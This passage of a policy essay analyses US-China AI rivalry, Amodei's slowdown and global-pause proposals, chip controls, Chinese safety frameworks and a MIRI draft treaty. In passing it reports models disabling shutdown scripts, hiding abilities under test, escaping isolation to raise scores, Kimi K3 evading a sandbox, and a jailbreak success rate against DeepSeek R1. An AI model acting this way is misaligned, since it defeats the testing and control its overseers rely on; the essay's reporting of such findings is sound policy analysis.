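In September, Amodei added a proposal to slow AI development. In the same essay, he urged the US government to stop sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei claimed that coordinating the pace of development would give developers time for safety work while the United States kept its lead. In November, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding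 the line on export controls".

A country can sometimes slow down and still stay ahead. Suppose a dangerous level of ability is 12 months of normal progress beyond the best American model. If the United States halves its pace, it gets there in 24 months and gains a year for safety research, about as much as Amodei hopes for. Whether China gets there first depends on how far behind it starts and how fast it moves.

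| China starts behind by | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Arrives in 21 months, 3 months before the US | Arrives in 28 months, 4 months after the US |
| 18 months | Arrives in 30 months, 6 months after the US | Arrives in 40 months, 16 months after the US |

The midpoint of Amodei's range for the American lead is nine months, and the midpoint of Anthropic's target for 2028 is 18 months. With an 18-month lead, the United States can safely halve its pace even if China continues at full speed, but with a nine-month lead it can do so only if something slows China by more than an eighth. This is the best argument for putting the lead first, though a safe slowdown also depends heavily on the controls working.

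The table treats China's speed as independent of America's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than the table suggests. But Amodei also wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The better that works, the less an American slowdown would hold them back, so he can't claim the full benefit of both.

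### From a lead to a deal

A lead is also supposed to give Washington bargaining power. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capabilities, and that such a lead would help persuade Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes using the lead to build a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Members would deny the equipment to adversaries, and the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both grow over time. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join.

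This is less convincing than the argument about time. Chip controls are useful in a negotiation if Washington is prepared to relax them in return for something. Amodei wants to keep them during the talks, and if they stay in place whatever Beijing does, they give it no reason to agree. The coalition is open to China, but members have to reject repression that relies on AI, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to change how it governs to join.

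The terms of a pause might also be a problem. A pause that froze both countries in place would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. The larger the American lead, the less attractive such a pause would look to China, unless China got something else out of it. The pact that Stafford and Trager describe can also fail when the gap is too large. Anthropic may well be right that a narrow lead is bad for bargaining, but that doesn't mean a wider one is always better.

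The United States can also build a lead and negotiate at the same time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends ways to preserve American leadership in AI, and in the same report it advises Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for periods of very fast progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. IFP notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Verification takes time to develop, so a government that waits until its lead is comfortable may have bargaining power but be unable to sign an agreement safely.

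### Why Americans doubt that China would comply

American distrust starts with the copying of American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American ones. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance who described it as a shortcut. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

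Another complaint is that Chinese companies get around American chip controls through smuggling and remote access. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Anthropic cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek's latest model, as of May 2026, was trained on chips that American companies may not sell to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres. This use of foreign data centres was legal when Anthropic published its paper, because American law covered the sale of the chips but not remote access to them.

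These cases are weaker evidence about Beijing's good faith than they may seem. Beijing never agreed to the American export controls, and a company that gets around another country's trade rules isn't breaking a treaty. Some of what Anthropic describes was lawful use of a gap in the rules. The smuggling does matter for verification, though. If $2.5 billion worth of servers can reach China unannounced, American officials don't know how many chips are there, and they would struggle to confirm that computers they don't know about have stopped training.

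Anthropic also accuses the Chinese government of using AI to hack companies and government agencies around the world, and says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. An American official who believes this will expect China to use any advantage it gains from a broken pause, and may also worry about what inspectors would learn if an agreement let them into American data centres.

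Another argument for keeping the lead is the safety record of Chinese laboratories. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed testing whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tried a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards) on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can remove whatever safeguards it has.

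That is a large difference, although R1-0528 was an old model by the end of 2026. Anthropic says an independent test in April 2026 found the same pattern in a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The company also acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in China worry about safety. Careless safeguards are a reason to fear a Chinese lead, but we can't infer from them whether the Chinese government would keep to a pause. It might be willing to stop a training run and still do little to prevent misuse of the models it already has.

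### Amodei's offer of a global pause

On December 6, 2026, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should pause if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He rated the chances of this as "very low", particularly of keeping such a pause going for long, but added that "we should try". According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment. China's foreign ministry responded on December 8 by calling for "genuine multilateralism", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

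The week before, Amodei had called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements conflict less than they appear to. One of his reasons in November was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a pause that China demonstrably kept would remove that reason. But he had also argued that AI would bring great benefits and could be built safely. Those reasons apply equally to a global pause, so he did partly change his position in December. He now seems to think that an extra year or two of research would be worth the delay, provided nobody overtakes the United States.

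He doesn't expect this, however. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him on the future he considers more realistic, a "global slowdown" that comes from several causes at once. Democracies would regulate their own companies. Chip controls, action against distillation and better security at the labs would slow China enough that "we can afford the pacing in democracies". China would also slow itself a little, because its leaders see AI as a political threat, much as they once saw their technology industry. The two sides would also negotiate a few limits, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

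Only the last of these requires an agreement with Beijing, so the plan can still work if talks fail, which is presumably why Amodei prefers it. But its parts may undermine each other. A government worried about the political effects of AI might well restrain its companies in quiet times. It has much less room to do so when a foreign power is openly trying to hold them back, because restraint then looks like helping that power. Amodei's forecast depends on Beijing reacting more to the threat AI poses at home than to the threat from Washington.

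### Whether seeking a lead creates the danger

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. But he asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) more bluntly accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. He notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

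If a three-year delay could leave an army as outmatched as medieval swordsmen, as Amodei suggests, Chinese leaders who believe him can't wait while the gap grows. They have strong reasons to hurry, copy what they can and buy smuggled chips. Americans then cite the copying and smuggling as proof that China can't be trusted with a deal. Chip controls thus create the same security dilemma that battleships once did. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern in 2021 and 2022 with the misuse of advanced AI in general became a concern with China in particular, and how the United States introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022.

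Defenders of the controls point out that China launched its industrial programmes for semiconductors, including *Made in China 2025*, years before the controls existed, so lifting them wouldn't end its ambitions in semiconductors. Anthropic adds that it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and that its quarrel is with authoritarian governments, not with the Chinese people. It also argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

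The history shows that the controls didn't create China's ambitions, but they may still have affected its urgency. A country can also want its own chip industry without wanting a race to superhuman AI. Deterrence is also only a partial answer. It may persuade a government not to start a war, but it gives that government no reason to stop training models and may well give it a reason to train them faster.

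How much all this alarms Beijing probably depends on how large a lead Washington seeks. In the table above, a nine-month lead and a modest drag on China were enough to let the United States halve its pace. In Anthropic's better scenario, the lead is up to two years and still growing, and Chinese companies are shut out of most of the world's markets. If the lead is meant to provide time for safety work, the smaller one would provide much of the time needed and frighten China less.

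### What counts as a lead

Bauschard thinks the case for keeping the American lead leaves out which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously amount to military domination, and he wonders why so many people treat model capabilities as decisive when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The Cairo Review similarly complains that American policymakers feared China would gain "unspecified advantages" from reaching human-level AI first.

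This is a fair criticism of Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", but Anthropic makes a better case. It wants the United States to lead by 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028, and it names four areas of competition: the intelligence of the models, how widely each country uses them at home, how widely it sells them abroad, and how well its politics withstands the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, so it doesn't believe that the country with the best model will necessarily win.

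Neither Anthropic nor Amodei says how big a lead would be enough. Anthropic wanted the lead to grow in May, while Amodei wanted in September to slow the companies that produce it. These positions are compatible only if China slows at least as much as the United States does. Without an agreed threshold, somebody can always argue that the United States should get a little further ahead before it slows down or makes an offer to Beijing. The United States already leads, and its government cites that lead as a reason to keep going.

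A national lead also does not reduce competition among the American laboratories. Amodei would address that through regulation, so his version of the argument depends on Congress as well as the export controls. Johnson has said that Congress should not impose a moratorium.

Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. Amodei can reply that this is why he wants to slow down, and that the lead provides the time to do so. The administration has no such reply. It argues that AI is powerful enough to decide the contest between two superpowers, but apparently doesn't think it would seriously endanger the winner. Both could be true if AI turns out to be easy to control, but Trump has offered little reason to think so beyond his confidence that the predicted dangers won't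 happen.

### Who profits from the argument

Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. The shares went on sale on November 19, 2026. A slowdown that binds every company tends to preserve their ranking. Chip controls weaken Chinese competitors, and rules against distillation protect the outputs that Anthropic sells. Anthropic also recommends that the government help spread American AI abroad.

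Amodei also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract recruits and customers. He acknowledges that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Much as he does with countries, he reasons that the careful company should lead so that it can influence the rest.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it may still be right. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, and limits on the pace of development would restrict Anthropic too. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Nvidia has a financial interest on the other side, since it loses sales when Washington keeps its chips out of China. Still, it matters which parts of the case come from sources other than Anthropic. The smuggling allegations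 rest on a criminal prosecution, and the comparison of safeguards comes from a government laboratory. Public information about the scale of distillation comes largely from the American companies that say they are its victims, and the forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is Anthropic's own.

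## The Chinese government's position and its distrust of a slowdown

Amodei's plan works best if Beijing slows Chinese companies a little for its own reasons and agrees to a few limits while the United States withholds chips. Chinese officials share more of his worry about losing control of AI than they show in their replies to him. But they also hold that every country has an equal right to develop AI, so a slowdown designed in the leading country looks to them like a way of denying that right.

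### What Beijing has proposed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. In it, China asks that AI stay under human control and that governments test systems according to the risk they pose. China also claims that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It objects to exclusive groups of countries and to using technological monopolies to hold others back, and it supports discussions at the United Nations (UN) about an international body to govern AI.

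China released its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most points are about spreading AI through data centres, open-source software, common technical standards and training for people in poorer countries. On safety, China asks for risk testing, shared information about threats and emergency plans.

At the same conference China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Eight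 more countries joined soon afterwards, while the organisation was still settling its leadership, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States isn't a member, so WAICO can't by itself produce an agreement between the two countries whose restraint matters most.

Of the three phrases that recur in these documents, "human control" sounds most like Amodei. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". These measures are meant to monitor a system and stop it when something goes wrong, but they don't limit how capable it may become. A government could adopt all of them and still train larger models every year.

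The "right to develop" is mainly an argument against American restrictions. In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, but chip controls are the obvious target. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese document on AI *anquan* can treat runaway models and trade sanctions as one subject. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, lists the use of export controls to cut countries off from chips and software as a supply-chain risk. An American official may see chip controls as a way to gain time for safety, but the framework treats them as a safety problem.

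"True multilateralism" means rules that all countries help to write, with the UN at the centre. UN secretary-general António Guterres similarly said at WAICO's launch that a handful of countries or companies couldn't govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Amodei's coalition of democracies is close to the kind of exclusive group that China rejected in 2023. But only a few countries can train frontier models, and waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree would delay a pause. China doesn't insist on waiting for such an agreement. On September 28, 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" while still asking for a central role for the UN, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

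### What Chinese regulators fear

TC260 has published its safety framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the first edition, TC260 would not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) took that edition as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models.

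The third edition came out on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development. It says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what humans can foresee and control. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also calls for research into norms for catastrophic risks that countries could agree on.

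Much of this could have come from Anthropic, but TC260 recommends a different response because it makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It wants regulators to grade risks, match safeguards to each grade and leave companies room for trial and error in "sandboxes", where officials can contain the damage if something goes wrong. A developer whose model falls into a high-risk grade should take more precautions, which resembles delaying a release more than pausing training.

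The framework is guidance rather than law. Regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in an interview reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that after its rules on generative AI, the internet regulator did not rush to issue more binding law and kept its influence through these yearly updates. The regulator has gone further on AI agents. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

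Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the regulator, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safeguards.

TC260 publishes the framework in English as well as Chinese, so some of it may be meant for foreign readers. But the concern about loss of control has remained through three editions and become more specific in each, and regulators have turned part of it into duties for Chinese companies. They wouldn't need to do that if the government only wanted to look responsible abroad.

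### Why a slowdown looks like containment

Chinese officials can see one reason for distrust in Amodei's September essay, where he wrote openly that his measures against China, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times quoted the passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator interviewed by the newspaper, called the two positions contradictory.

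Even a pause that treats both countries alike could leave China worse off if chip controls continued. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 20, and both countries stop large training runs for a year but keep buying chips. The Americans add 60 units, and the Chinese, who can't buy the best chips, add 6. When training starts again, the American advantage has grown from 5 to 1 to slightly more than 6 to 1, so China has less chance of catching up than before, even though it kept its word. The numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever the leader's stock of chips grows by a larger percentage than the follower's.

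A pause of several years could instead favour China. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. If both countries stopped training for that long, Chinese factories could close much of the hardware gap while American models stopped improving. So Beijing has more reason to fear a pause of several months with chip controls in place than one of several years, while Washington has more reason to fear the longer pause. A deal that also limited the growth of data centres, or relaxed some chip controls for as long as China complied, would partly address China's objection.

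According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing sees an irony in an American request for cooperation that comes with limits on the compute China would need. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap.

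The Chinese government also worries about hostile models, as Bessent does. The Straits Times reported that on September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a government outlet that American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A pause in training would not affect models that already exist. From Chen's position, stopping now would leave the United States with the better tools for breaking into networks, and China without the model it might want for defence.

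Some Chinese commentators go further and deny that anyone in the United States means to slow down. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Two months later Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, so he was wrong about at least one company, although the delay was short.

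Amodei and Speaker Johnson both want the United States to stay ahead, so the experts Qi interviewed also treat them as advocates of the same policy. But a rule that slowed American laboratories could shrink the US lead, which is why Johnson opposes a moratorium. If the only purpose were to contain China, chip controls without a slowdown would work better.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Qi that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way they would treat those countries. Jervis made a similar criticism of Acheson, who couldn't imagine that the Soviet Union might sincerely fear NATO. But Chinese commentators may be making the same mistake when they assume that American engineers can't sincerely fear their own models.

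### How officials and state media replied to Amodei

The Chinese foreign ministry first responded to Amodei in brief remarks on September 14, 2026. Guo told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts at sound global governance, and he asked all sides to promote "open and inclusive" development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to both the calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States. Guo didn't say which of the two he meant by fear-mongering. He neither offered to slow Chinese development nor ruled it out.

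The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was much harsher. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that an editorial in the tabloid called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's development and shut it out of global governance. The tabloid also argued on safety grounds that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Its editorials show what the authorities are happy for Chinese readers to hear, but they don't commit the government or its negotiators.

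In its news pages, the paper quoted academics who made more specific points. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Stan reports that Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at a Shenzhen institute, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. Liu's inference is reasonable given Amodei's rhetoric. If AI matters as much as Amodei thinks, a foreign government will read his essays as something close to American policy, even though Trump rejected his proposal within days.

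Stan also presents the Chinese commerce ministry's accusation that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" as a response to the essay. But the ministry had said almost the same thing on September 9, three days before the essay appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the earlier statement was a reply to American accusations about distillation, which the ministry called a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. In that statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional" discussions on AI. Its harshest words were therefore probably about a trade dispute rather than slowing AI.

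In December 2026 Amodei changed his request, and China's reply also changed in tone. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) reports the exchange of December 8. A Bloomberg reporter asked whether China agreed with a coordinated effort to slow AI like the one Amodei had described, which would be global and verifiable and include China. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China had noted the remarks. She said governments should judge carefully how much to regulate and promptly improve measures against loss of control. She added that China supported in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and elsewhere, leading to a governance framework with broad consensus.

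Mao neither accepted nor rejected the pause. Beijing could later use her remark about judging how much to regulate to argue that the pause goes too far, or her remark about loss of control as a reason to discuss it. She also didn't repeat the charge of fear-mongering, perhaps because Amodei was now offering China a part in the arrangement, or because the two governments had opened their own dialogue since September and Beijing didn't want to spoil it.

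A day later she was asked about reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead over China. Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026) quotes her warning against attempts to "seek absolute advantage and technological monopoly". She said China would firmly safeguard its right to development. The two answers suggest that Beijing is willing to talk about controlling AI but not about accepting a permanent American lead.

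### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

The American fear of pausing alone rests partly on a mistake if China isn't trying to build superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. But in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing towards AGI or superintelligence, and he warned that talk of a race could help bring one about.

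Chinese economic policy gives him a good deal of support. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, covers the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The latest Five-Year Plan also makes AI adoption a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. In his July 2026 speech, Xi talked about upgrading traditional industries and bringing AI into the physical world.

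Chinese laboratories describe larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Talking this way attracts engineers and investors, so executives have reason to do it whatever they believe. But American executives have the same incentive, and few people doubt that they are trying to build AGI.

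Another objection is that Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics and supporters may both be looking for the wrong kind of race. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a programme to put AI into Wuhan's factories, commerce and public administration, where it would learn from real-world data, and presents this as an alternative path to AGI. On this view, a plan full of applications could be compatible with pursuing AGI, and even part of that pursuit. This reading is hard to test, however, because any country that uses AI widely would seem to be on the same path.

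The chip shortage also makes the evidence hard to interpret. A government that wanted superintelligence but couldn't buy enough computing power might well concentrate on applications, and so might a government with no interest in superintelligence. Their policies would look alike until chips became plentiful. A state programme to gather scarce chips for a single giant training run would be better evidence of a race than subsidies for smart factories.

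The Chinese government seems to care most about spreading AI through the economy, while several Chinese companies want to reach the frontier and go beyond it. The government lets them try, and may come to share their goal. TC260's drafters now treat recursive self-improvement as already visible. Officials who believe them have a reason for caution, but also a new reason to worry about what happens if American laboratories get there first.

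This affects what kind of pause China might accept. If its leaders mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and offices, a limit on the largest training runs would hurt them less than it would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, whose valuations depend on building the best model. Chinese companies could go on improving and selling smaller models. A freeze on research or deployment would be much harder for Beijing to accept, because it would hold back the AI Plus plan itself.

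China has also begun to treat its AI as something to protect. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

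The draft is a little awkward for Beijing, which has complained about American controls for years. It is narrower than the American rules in one respect, since it leaves foreign customers free to use Chinese models online. It shows that Chinese officials regard some AI technology as strategic, but it is far from proof that they are racing to superintelligence. It could also be useful in a negotiation, because each government would have controls it could offer to relax. A licensing system might also let officials block the release of an open-weight model they judged too dangerous.

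### Safety testing and company promises

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of 18 Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, the laboratory tried to set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross.

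The researchers found that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons.

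These results are old for late 2026, and the reassuring findings about cyberattacks look especially weak now. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it. The work is more useful as evidence that Chinese researchers are testing for several of the same dangers that worry Anthropic, including AI that improves AI without supervision. Experts from the two countries would therefore have something concrete to compare.

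In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangers before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices. Anthropic found that few leading Chinese laboratories had published safety results in 2025. Companies may run tests without publishing the results, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust a pause can rely only on evidence it can see.

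Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that the new framework combines companies' own tests with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed permanent independent monitors inside AI companies. Su thinks Beijing's central control over infrastructure and business may make it better able than Washington to respond to an AI disaster, though Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

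## The case for joint restraint

Advocates of joint restraint think the United States and China would both be safer if they held back together. Some want the two governments to halt the development of superintelligence by treaty. Others think a treaty is out of reach for now and want to start with small agreements on threats to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

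The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team drafted a 15-article treaty, with notes on precedents, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. The main limits would be on the compute used to train a model.

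| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a near-frontier model of early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would allow. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size would need about two years at full capacity to reach the ceiling.

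A limit on compute alone wouldn't work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 80 times as much compute at the start. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training, into training across scattered computers, and into faster AI chips, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

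People could go on using existing models. Companies could train small ones and develop AI for particular jobs such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or driving. The technical body could exempt from the ceiling any projects it judged safe. Chip factories could keep working, though the council might cap their annual output.

The treaty has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military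 strikes. The other members would promise not to treat these responses as aggression.

The draft would give Beijing some of what it wants. China would have the same vote as the United States, and members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so the chip controls that Amodei wants to keep would mostly end. But the research rules would also stop Chinese companies from improving their own AI chips while they were still years behind, and the draft wouldn't guarantee them the machines needed to make better ones. A council of two also fits badly with China's demand for rules that all countries help to write.

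Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Washington would give up its lead under the treaty. They also accept that the treaty would forgo useful AI, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that a government might abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts find plausible, makes the treaty worthwhile. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny has little reason to agree.

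Part of the draft is already out of date. Scher and colleagues concentrated on stopping new training because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem to them capable of doing much to bring superintelligence closer. About a year later, Amodei attributed most of AI's recent acceleration to its growing ability to build its own successors. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would also have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and more intrusive.

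### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from assumptions that supporters of racing already hold. The usual case for racing assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent. It also assumes that other governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would be extremely dangerous.

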